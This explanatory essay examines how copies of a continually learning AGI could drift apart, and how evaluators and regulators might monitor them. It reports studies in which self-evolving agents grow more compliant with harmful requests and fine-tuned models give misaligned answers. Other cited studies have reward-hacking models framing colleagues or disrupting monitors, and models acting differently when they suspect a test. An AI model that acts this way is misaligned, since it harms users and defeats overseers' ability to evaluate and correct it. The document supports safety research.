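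A common upbringing may make twins' values more alike, but not their temperaments. In the simplest version of the twin method, the shared environment's contribution is twice the correlation between fraternal twins minus the correlation between identical twins. That gives 2 × 0.41 − 0.49 = 0.33 for social values and about zero for personality. Copies of an AGI that have a common upbringing might therefore keep more similar values. The influence may not last, though. Across most traits, twins resemble each other less after adolescence, and in one study of conservatism the differences due to genes appeared only after about age 20.

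### Are copies more like each other than twins are?

Identical twins start to differ in the womb, and each has to learn language, habits and the consequences of lying separately. Copies of an AGI would inherit all of this learning from the original, so for some time after copying they should be much more alike than any twins.

The same adult at two times might be a better comparison than twins. Suppose that people's scores on some trait at age 30 correlate at 0.8 with their scores at age 40. If we could duplicate each person at 30, each duplicate's score at 40 would correlate at 0.8 with the original's score at 30. If the two duplicates changed independently, their scores at 40 would correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The 0.8 is invented, but researchers who follow adults over time could supply a real figure. That figure would probably still overstate how similar copies remain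 when they go to new jobs, since most adults' surroundings change little.

Copies could end up less alike than twins, mainly because their jobs could differ so much. Twins usually grow up in the same country and decade and go to similar schools. In the meta-analysis, 34% of the studies used American twins, while Africa and South America together supplied less than 1%. A correlation from such a narrow range of lives can't be extended to one copy that approves loans and another that interrogates prisoners. Even mice with the same genes can behave very differently when their circumstances differ. *Genetically identical mice express alternative reproductive tactics depending on social conditions* (Zipple, Vogt and Sheehan, 2024) reports a case in which their way of reproducing varied.

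Copies could also age at different rates. If one ran at human speed and another ran ten times faster, after two calendar years the first would have 2 years of new experience and the second would have 20. If they had been copied after a 20-year upbringing, the faster one would have doubled its total experience. Twins are always the same age, so twin research can't show how such an age gap would affect copies.

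Twin correlations also don't detect drift that everyone shares, because changing everyone by the same amount leaves the correlations unchanged. They measure how similar twins are relative to how much unrelated people differ, and there is no population of unrelated AGIs for the same comparison. A correlation of 0.49 for people's values therefore can't be used to predict how often two copies would disagree about whether to deceive a customer.

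Studies of clones and identical twins show that the same genes and nearly the same surroundings don't guarantee the same behaviour, and that accidents can have lasting effects when learning or competition reinforces them. These studies can't show how quickly copies of a mature mind would diverge, or whether their values would change as much as their habits, because no animal or person has ever been duplicated as an adult with its memories intact.

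## What has been measured in AI systems that learn after release?

Unlike biologists, AI developers can save a trained mind, start several copies and give each a different history, but few have tried it. Most experiments compare one changed system with its original, which shows how much that system changed but not whether other copies would have changed the same way. Nearly all of these experiments use LLMs.

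*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers on the subject. It calls an agent self-evolving if the agent's own experience updates something it will use again, such as its weights, memory, tools or workflow rules. In the two main safety experiments below, the weights stay frozen and only the material around the model changes.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

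In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a memory for lessons from earlier tasks. These tasks were all harmless, such as finding things on websites or doing chores in a simulated home. Before each new task, the model looked up the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then made harmful requests and counted how many the models carried out.

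The share rose for every model on all three safety tests. On the web-browsing test it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 23% for Claude, and from 47% to 59% on average across the seven models. On the household test the average rose from 22% to 30%.

Those agents used a fixed set of lessons. In a second version, the memory kept growing as the agent worked, and the researchers repeated the household safety test every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original rate. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

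The lessons described how to get things done but contained little about when to stop. To check that the lessons were the cause, the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 51% with the lessons. Adding records of past refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

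Seven different models drifted in the same direction, which suggests that copies of any one of them would probably do the same. The study gives one result per model on each test, so it can't show how far apart two copies of GPT-4o would have drifted.

The benchmark *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that could revise their operating instructions, memory procedures or tools, as well as their notes. Each agent worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data. It first did everyday tasks and could make revisions in response to feedback. The researchers then switched off revision and gave it new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. A paired agent that had never revised anything took the same tests. The researchers ran all 48 of these sequences on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6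 Luna.

The agents that had revised themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. They also failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unrevised agents never failed. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the revised agent failed, which helps explain the zero. Across every version of every task they tried, the failure rates were 32.2% for the revised agents and 24.2% for the unrevised ones. This comparison is fairer, though the search influenced these figures too.

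Some of the failures came from small conveniences, such as a tool one agent wrote that removed sensitive details only if its user asked. The researchers also examined 480 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out what to do) from Kimi K2.5. The unrevised agents overrode a safety boundary in 20.8% of their traces, and the revised agents did so in 39.2%. The share of traces in which the agent held on to an unsupported claim was 43.3% for the unrevised agents and 69.6% for the revised ones.

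Das and colleagues note that the same task might lead one run to adopt a risky habit, another to make a different change and a third to change nothing. They therefore looked for runs that went wrong. They showed that harmful histories exist and that all three models are vulnerable to them, but not what fraction of copies would go through one.

### A product that changed between releases

The best record of a working product comes from an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 interviews that reviewers scored between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability improved by 0.53 standard deviations over that period. The largest increase, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded release.

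Nobody knows what caused it. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier may have updated a model without renaming it. The applicants may also have changed, since software jobs made up a growing share of the interviews that spring. The agent may not have learned anything, so this is weak evidence about continual learning. But it shows that an evaluation can go out of date even when the owner's records show no change. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a check, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release had happened. The plausible range is one to 21 weeks.

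The study included only one agent, so there was no spread between copies to measure. In a study with several copies, strict and lenient reviewers could make identical copies look different if a different person checked each one. Here, two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, which is more than the agent's whole improvement.

### Narrow training with broad effects

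A brain-like AGI would store what it learned in its weights, so experiments that change weights are more relevant. The best-known is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

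Later work found similar results with other kinds of bad training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of a model, trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The three versions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

These versions resemble three copies with different jobs, so the formula for common drift and spread applies to them. Each kind of training increased the model's preference for 50 misaligned answers over acceptable ones. On a logarithmic scale, the increases were 0.448, 0.470 and 0.412, with an average of 0.443. The squared common drift is about 0.197 and the variance between the versions is about 0.0006, so more than 99% of the change was common drift.

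I would expect less agreement among copies with real jobs.

All three versions had learned to give bad advice, so their histories were alike in the most important way. The 50 answers also came from the medical version.

Training copies of a model on very different data can change them in unrelated ways. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions in which different training data shifted a model's internal activity, using a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on medical advice made that version more misaligned, which suggests that a repair that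 works on one copy could make another worse.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, kept the data the same and varied the learning schedule, which controls how much the weights change at each stage. They hoped to find a version that learned the bad financial advice equally well but stayed better aligned in general, but did not. The route the weights took during training seems to have mattered little here, unlike in a system with several attractors.

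Results also depend on the choice of test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined models that had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. All of them scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet one became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 training datasets, and finds that deception rose most consistently while other behaviours varied widely. It doesn't show how much of that variation was due to chance, because repeating all 104 combinations would have cost too much.

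### The same history with different luck

A random seed is a number that determines a computer's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. Repeating a training run with new seeds is a little like giving several copies the same experience with different chance variations, though a new seed can also change the starting values of some of the weights.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Every combination became substantially more willing to help, so the runs drifted in the same direction. They also differed somewhat from one another. In the most extreme case, one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Part of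 that gap may be noise in the test, since a single model's score also changed when the researchers retested it.

They also trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, and its safety declined much less. So the damage came mainly from the new content rather than the training process. By analogy, a copy whose job taught it little might keep more of its original character.

Spread can also be large on one behaviour and hidden in the overall score. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models on documents about how to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded them for passing tests on which cheating was possible. They used two seeds per model. Both runs of two Olmo models learned to cheat, with these rates of misaligned behaviour afterwards:

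| Run | Average over all tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages for each pair are close, but in both pairs the first run was more likely to frame a colleague and the second was more likely to disrupt a monitor. Two runs are too few to show how large the gap typically is. The researchers also chose by hand the moment to test in each run, and that choice could account for some of the difference.

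Some traits hardly vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained three times to reason in Greek. All three versions always did so, but the share of problems they failed to answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Two copies could therefore look identical on the behaviour their developer trained most carefully and still differ greatly elsewhere.

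Researchers often have data on the variation between training runs but don't report it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the average of three seeds for most experiments, which shows the drift the runs share but not how much they differ. Error bars can also mislead. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) warns that pooling many test results from a few training runs can understate the variation between runs. Asking one copy 1,000 questions measures that copy precisely but doesn't show how much it differs from other copies.

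### The same tasks in a different order

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to copies learning separately, in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Like Zhao and colleagues, they used agents that save lessons in a memory. They started three runs from the same state and gave them the same web tasks in the same order, then tried two random orders.

An agent without a memory already varies from run to run. Adding a memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons, reduced it in five and left it unchanged in two. With one kind of memory, the gap between the best and worst of three runs on tasks with maps grew from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. A single comparison is unreliable because, with only three runs on each side, the standard deviation would triple by chance about one time in ten, so the pattern across all 24 is more convincing.

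The map tasks also show how copies can separate. The map website sometimes failed to load, and an agent would then estimate the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method in its memory. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the method later. Copy A's habit of hiding mistakes also grew from a lucky start.

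Changing the order of the tasks had a larger effect. In the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, one kind of memory raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, a gain small enough to be luck. When the tasks came in random order, the same memory lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Giving the agents clearer information about their tasks and surroundings recovered 31% of the loss. These copies had all faced the same tasks by the end, so copies with different jobs might differ more.

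Averages can also hide a few copies that do very badly. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,800 sequences of trading tasks and tested agents repeatedly as they learned. Agents that learned with a method called SkillOpt forgot more of an earlier skill than agents that didn't learn at all. The extra loss averaged 0.53 on the benchmark's scale, but 5.2 in the worst tenth of results. That tenth accounts for nearly all of the overall average, so an owner who checked only a few agents could easily have missed the problem.

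These measurements all concern skill at tasks. The nearest equivalent for character is a simulation in *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026), which follows pairs of initially identical artificial "twins" for 40 turns. Twins with different histories diverged 1.87 times as much as twins with the same history. The simulation used ten pairs and no trained model, and its designers built in the assumption that past choices accumulate into an identity. The result shows that their theory is internally consistent, but real copies might behave differently.

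### Would a brain-like AGI change in the same way?

A brain-like AGI probably won't change at the same speed as the agents in these experiments. A note can affect an agent's behaviour the first time the agent reads it, which may be why safety fell so early in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A brain-like AGI would more often adjust a learned estimate a little at a time, so it might change more slowly, but its owner couldn't undo the change by deleting a file.

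LLMs may also lose their safety for a reason that wouldn't apply to Byrnes's hypothetical AGI. Developers first train an LLM on a huge amount of text and add most of its safe behaviour afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that further training may overwrite some of that safe behaviour and bring back older patterns. Byrnes's AGI would have a reward function that kept working after release, and if the function was good, it could repair some of the damage.

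Whether emergent misalignment would carry over to a brain-like AGI depends on its cause. Some researchers think that a model trained on bad examples adopts a villainous persona it knows from human writing. If so, a system that didn't learn mainly by imitating text might be much less prone to it. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation. They found that the less a question resembled the training data, the less misaligned the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that they had only told to act out a persona didn't show this pattern. If they are right, emergent misalignment is closer to ordinary generalisation. A brain-like AGI would also generalise, since in Byrnes's rough model of value, a plan gets a higher score if it shares parts with plans that have succeeded.

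Agents that learn entirely from reward are a closer match to brain-like AGI than LLMs are. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies simulated bodies that learn to move, which can develop different gaits and ways of recovering their balance when trained with different random seeds. To measure how much trained agents differ, it suggests putting every pair in the same situations, calculating how much their probabilities of each action differ, and averaging the results. An owner could do this with copies of an AGI, as long as some of the situations put honest copies at a disadvantage.

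*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes how small disturbances early in learning can push agents into lasting individual habits. But these agents learn from scratch, so they are more like the clonal fish than like copies of an experienced adult.

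## Which copy does a safety evaluation vouch for?

A safety evaluation before release supports a claim about one saved state of the AGI under the test conditions. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 improper requests to the original AGI and it agrees to 20. They can conclude that this state agrees about 2% of the time, given similar requests and the same judge. Applying that figure to a copy that has since spent six months working in a shipping office requires further assumptions, some of which no longer hold because the copy has kept learning.

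### From the tested state to a working copy

| Premise | Frozen system | Copy after six months of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is running the state that evaluators tested | True if the owner keeps good records | True only at the moment of release |
| The state hasn't changed since the test | True by design | False |
| The copies are alike, so one can stand for all | True by design | Less true the more their histories differ |
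| The work resembles the test | Needs evidence | Needs evidence for each job, and the copy's own actions affect what it meets next |
| The system behaves the same when it suspects a test | Needs evidence | Needs new evidence, because the copy may have learned to recognise tests |

The last two premises are doubtful even for frozen systems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real users' queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries, though the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write. Outsiders can't easily check the first premise. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews public documentation from 13 model developers and hosting companies and finds that none fully connects a published safety evaluation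 to the system customers use.

Barez illustrates the effect of continual learning with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which learns from the suggestions users accept, reject and correct. Before release, it refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Over the next six months, it could pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who ask about them for good reasons. It could also come to drop refusals sooner when users push back, because most of those users turn out to be legitimate. It might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions evaluators ask, and answer them more carefully. All of this could happen without anyone attacking CodeBot or meaning to change it.

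Safety training also loses what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls its last-mover advantage. Little now comes after safety training to overwrite it, but a continual learner keeps changing. More thorough testing before release can't fully make up for this. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee its alignment after even one change to its weights, though they don't claim that models this fragile are common in practice.

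Constant testing would create another problem, because CodeBot would learn from the tests and might learn to pass them rather than to be safe. An owner who can copy the system can get around this by saving a working copy's state, starting a duplicate from it, testing the duplicate and then deleting it. The working copy never experiences the test, although it could still learn about tests from its reading.

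### Testing whole careers

To follow a system's trajectory, Pacchiardi and colleagues use a behavioural profile to summarise its capabilities and propensities at each point, because its full state is too large to compare directly with another system's. The profile leaves out memorised facts, as well as affordances, which are the tools and permissions the system has at work. Two copies with the same profile could therefore pose different risks if only one can make payments.

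Ordinary use can change a profile in unexpected ways. In one example, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. An attacker could also change a profile deliberately, for example through a long series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually weakens the system's refusals.

Ideally, evaluators would test a system again each time it learned something. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns often and separately for each user, so they propose two tools instead.

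The first tool is a sandbox in which many copies go through long simulated histories. Evaluators can script a history, simulate users who react to the copy, or let the copy choose its next task. At regular intervals, they pause learning, measure the copy's profile, and then resume. The results should show which profiles the system can reach and how likely it is to reach them through ordinary use or under attack.

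The second is a monitor that forecasts how a working copy will change. It is trained on data from the sandbox. Each example pairs a copy's state and upcoming experiences with the profile evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor might then warn that another month in a certain office would probably make a copy too willing to hide mistakes. It should also report how uncertain each forecast is and flag copies that are becoming harder to predict.

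This remains a proposal, and the existing tests of this kind cover only narrow areas. The repeated safety checks by Zhao and colleagues come fairly close to a simple sandbox. In one of their longer runs, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 52% to just over 55%. An evaluator would need about 4,300 independent requests at each check to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 52% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

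### Could anyone forecast a copy's future?

Both tools could fail if the copies are chaotic or have several attractors. With chaos, a monitor that worked in the sandbox could fail on real copies. With several attractors, every simulated career might end well, yet a rare sequence of events could still lead a real copy to a worse attractor. Simulating more careers might reveal such an attractor but could not prove that none exists.

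Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to evaluate, starting with a contractive update rule, which makes trajectories more predictable. However, the contractive rule in the example of the hidden mistakes soon erased most of what a copy had inherited. An owner who knew what such a copy would experience could forecast its behaviour well, but the evaluation of the original would soon be irrelevant.

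They also suggest choosing the system's drives with evaluation in mind. Curiosity makes a learner more sensitive to small differences, but also helps it get unstuck. A drive to avoid surprise makes behaviour steadier but could trap the system in a bad attractor. The behaviour of a brain-like AGI's copies might therefore be hard to forecast unless programmers turned down its curiosity drive before copying it.

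Their other two suggestions limit learning directly. A developer could stop a copy from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the copy. Developers would have to adopt these measures voluntarily, and a copy that stops learning is worth less to its owner.

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five objections:

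- **No general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple attractors.** They reply that only experiments can settle this. That seems right, but it means their own approach might not work.
- **Output filters are enough.** Developers calibrate filters on the released version, so a filter could miss faults that a copy develops later. It could also block things that the copy has since learned to handle safely.
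- **Developers already explore what a model might become.** They do this by fine-tuning and attacking it before release, but that ignores what a particular copy is about to experience.
- **Methods from traditional online learning would work.** Those methods test a system after each step on a list of well-defined tasks. A general-purpose system that learns separately for each user has too many tasks and too many versions.
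- **Nobody can test today's LLM agents thoroughly anyway, because users keep building new ones.** They agree that this is a problem, and see their approach as part of the solution.

### What 300 clean careers would show

Suppose evaluators put 300 test copies through simulated six-month careers and none of them turns dangerous. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1% the chance is 4.9%, so a rate much higher than that is hard to believe. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general formula for a test with no failures. For 300 careers and 95% confidence, it becomes:

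upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the owner then released 100,000 copies, this result would still be consistent with about 1,000 dangerous ones. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. If one of the 300 had turned dangerous, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%.

Lowering the bound takes many more careers, as the rounded figures in this table show.

| Simulated careers, none dangerous | Upper bound on the rate | Dangerous copies it allows among 100,000 | Simulated experience |
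|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 150 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,500 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 15,000 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 150,000 years |

Together, the 100,000 real copies would gain 50,000 years of experience in their first six months, so the last row requires three times as much experience in simulation as the copies would gain at work. Kaur similarly concludes that today's safety tests can provide good evidence against common failures but not against very rare ones.

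These bounds assume the careers are independent. Suppose the evaluators simulated only 12 employers and sent 25 copies to each. Copies with the same employer would tend to turn out alike, so the 300 careers would provide less information than 300 independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 careers are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3.3%. Asking each copy more questions wouldn't help much, because a copy's whole career counts as one trial.

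The bounds also hold only if the tests catch every dangerous copy they examine. Evaluators can check this by making some copies dangerous and counting how many the tests detect. If the tests caught only 60% of them, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

The simulated careers must also resemble the real ones. If 5% of real jobs were of a kind nobody had simulated, every copy in those jobs could turn dangerous without contradicting the test. The result would then allow about 5,900 dangerous copies. The simulation can't show what share of real jobs it missed, and simulating more careers of the same kinds doesn't help. As Kaur points out, a clean result puts no limit on what happens in use without an assumption about how the simulated careers relate to the real ones.

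It's also hard to make a simulated career convincing. Apollo Research (2026) reports that frontier models sometimes behave differently when they think someone is evaluating them. A copy would have six months to notice that its customers are simulated. Evaluators have to prevent real harm during the test, and a copy that notices it can't do any damage could take that as evidence that the setting isn't real.

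Sometimes evaluators don't know what kind of failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to bound the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid even if evaluators check it after every test and stop once it is low enough. Evaluators could treat a copy's whole career as one test if every career began from the same saved state. But the guarantee applies to a fixed system and a known range of tasks, so tests of six-month careers wouldn't cover what a copy might do in its seventh month.

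### When should the owner test again?

Retesting every copy may be practical if it happens weekly rather than after every lesson. An hour of tests would take up about 0.6% of each copy's week, whether the owner had ten copies or 100,000. The bottleneck would be human review. At ten minutes per copy, reviewing 100,000 copies would take about 16,700 hours a week, the work of more than 400 full-time reviewers.

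False alarms would add to that work. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 copies are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 1,090 copies, and only 90 of those would be dangerous.

Testing a random sample of working copies takes far fewer resources. If 300 copies all pass, the owner gets the same 1% bound as from 300 simulated careers, without assuming that the simulation was realistic. The owner can also use the sample to measure common drift and spread. But the copies have done their work by then, so any harm has already happened. If 100 of the 100,000 copies were dangerous, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including even one. Sampling is therefore good at finding faults that many copies share, but it would probably miss a rare dangerous copy.

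Another option is to retest a copy only when it has changed by more than some threshold, as Barez suggests. *RADE* (2026) describes a simple measure of change for this purpose, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a human. This measure can't detect a change in the content of an answer, so a copy that started to lie but still answered the same questions would score zero. Small changes can also add up without triggering a retest. If a copy chose a different outcome on a new 1% of requests every week, it would never exceed a weekly threshold of 2%, but after six months it would differ from the original on about a quarter of requests. The owner should therefore also compare each copy with the version that evaluators tested.

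A monitor's alarms depend heavily on its thresholds. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers made seven of 17 agents drift. With well-chosen thresholds, the monitor raised a serious alarm for all seven and no others. When the threshold for one drifted agent was more than twice as high, the monitor gave only a mild warning for that agent. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which forecasts safety violations within single tasks, calls the choice of threshold a policy decision and recommends a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

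Barez hopes that evaluators will eventually look inside the system as well. If they knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those after every batch of learning and might see a safeguard weaken before behaviour changed. This would take new research, because today's methods for studying a model's internals mostly rely on the model staying fixed. He also suggests separating stable parts, which hold the safe behaviour, from parts that keep learning. A brain-like AGI would already be divided like this, but that wouldn't be enough, because its values would be in the part that keeps learning.

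An owner could also limit how much a copy learns before someone reviews it. After 500 hours of experience, for example, a copy would keep working but stop learning until it passed the review. This gives the firmest protection against unreviewed change, but it holds back the copies that learn most. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that changes that are safe separately may not be safe in combination, so the review would have to cover the combined effect of everything the copy had learned. Chen and colleagues recommend that an owner who repairs a failed copy test it again after it has resumed learning, since the original cause of the failure may still be there.

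Zhang and Esposito give a formula for the best interval between tests:

*h* = √(2*c* / *κq*)

Here *c* is the cost of a round of tests, *q* is how fast the system drifts (in variance per week) and *κ* is the cost of relying on out-of-date information. If one copy runs ten times as fast as another, it drifts ten times as much per week and does ten times as much work, so *q* and *κ* both increase tenfold and the interval between tests shrinks to a tenth. The owner should therefore schedule tests by how much experience a copy has had rather than by the calendar.

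The formula assumes steady drift, but the interviewing agent in the study changed mostly in a few jumps, so it would make sense to add a test whenever a copy gets a new job, a new employer or new tools. The model also implies that testing has no value unless the owner can act on the results.

The best plan is probably to combine these methods. The owner could track an easily computed measure of how much each copy has changed, retest any copy that crosses the threshold, and require a review after a set amount of experience. Random tests of copies below the threshold would show how often the measure fails to flag a copy that needs retesting.

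### The evaluator changes too

Evaluators change, just as copies do. Zhang and Esposito found large differences between human reviewers and argue that each new version of an AI judge should count as a new reviewer. If the owner replaces the judge, every copy might look safer or less safe.

Saved states let the owner separate changes in the judge from changes in the copy. Suppose the old judge found that the original agreed to 2% of improper requests, and six months later a new judge finds 5% for one of the copies. The owner can restart the original from its saved state and have the new judge score it on the same requests. If the new judge gives the original 4%, then two percentage points of the increase came from the judge and one from the copy. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends this kind of rescoring. It also warns that a different judge isn't necessarily independent,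 because judges that learned from the same data may have the same blind spots. A copy of the AGI would therefore be an especially poor judge.

A test can also go out of date even if the judge stays the same. If a tax rule changes, an old test will mark a copy wrong for having learned the new rule. The old test also won't cover any new kinds of fraud that appear. Evaluators therefore need to keep some old questions for comparison and add new ones for coverage. When a new question reveals a fault in a copy, they should also ask the original the same question. If the original has the fault too, learning after release didn't cause it, and every copy may have inherited it.

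## How do existing rules certify products that change after approval?

Regulators already deal with products that change after testing, such as aircraft that wear out and medical software that manufacturers update. A regulator can approve a design, an individual item or a process of change. The choice matters for the 1,000 copies because they match one another only on their first day. No regulator has had to apply these rules to a brain-like AGI, so how they would apply to the copies is debatable.

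### One certificate for the design and one for each aircraft

In civil aviation, a manufacturer first obtains a type certificate for a design, but each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly. The US authority issues one if the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and the certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly. Small aircraft generally need an inspection every year, and those that carry people for hire also need one every 100 flying hours. Airlines follow continuous maintenance programmes instead.

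A type certificate for the AGI could cover the original's saved state, learning algorithm and reward function. A new copy would be easier to check against the approved design than a new aircraft is, because a computer could compare the copy's files with the original's bit by bit. But the copy would stop matching as soon as it learned something.

An aircraft also departs from its design as it wears, but a mechanic can replace a worn brake with one that meets the specification. The only sure way to return a copy to its specification is to reload the saved state, which deletes everything the copy has learned on the job. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a copy was safe without expecting it to match the design. Aircraft manuals specify how long a crack can safely be, but nobody has written similar limits for how much an AGI can safely change.

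Aviation's inspections based on hours of use would work better, because they suit copies that run at different speeds. If inspections were due every 100 hours, a copy working around the clock would need one every four days or so, and 1,000 such copies would need about 1,680 a week.

If aviation authorities find a dangerous fault in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, they can also issue an airworthiness directive, which orders every owner to inspect or repair theirs. If one copy of the AGI had learned to hide mistakes, a similar order could make owners check the other 999. This would work well against common drift, but less well against a fault that came from one copy's own history. Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordering the same repair for every copy could make some of them worse.

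### Approving changes to medical software in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by including future changes in the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

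- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. According to the National Law Review, the FDA issued the current guidance on 18 August 2025. An earlier version came out in December 2024. In *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), the law firm Ropes & Gray suggested that the plans might be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

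For software that detects strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every three months on new scans, test it on 2,000 unseen scans, and release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes. The assessment of effects might cover whether retraining could make the software worse at reading images from older scanners. A version that also detected tumours would be outside the plan and need a new application.

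The FDA can approve a device together with a limited process for changing it. A manufacturer can propose updates that differ between hospitals or patients, so in principle this process could cover copies of an AGI that diverge.

However, there seems to be no public example of an FDA-authorised device that retrains its model separately at each hospital. The closest examples are devices that adapt to individual patients, such as the iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023. It starts with only the wearer's body weight and keeps adjusting its doses, so iLets worn by different people come to behave differently. But an iLet controls the dose of a single drug, and a glucose sensor soon shows whether the dose was right. An AGI in an office could change in many more ways, and its mistakes might go unnoticed for years.

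Separate learning would also make testing much more expensive. If the stroke software learned separately at 1,000 hospitals, the manufacturer would have to test 4,000 new versions a year instead of four. It could use the same 2,000 scans for all of them, but might then miss a version that had become worse at reading its own hospital's scans. Giving each hospital its own set of 2,000 test scans would require two million scans with confirmed diagnoses.

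Pacchiardi and colleagues report that Vokinger and colleagues argue for monitoring medical devices in use after approval and running standardised tests while the devices learn. For example, each hospital's version of the stroke software might get the same test every week. This adds something like aviation's inspection of individual items, but it suits software with one well-defined task better than a general-purpose AGI.

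### How the EU AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has rules specifically for continual learning. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems used for purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before releasing such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most of these purposes, including hiring, providers do the assessment themselves.

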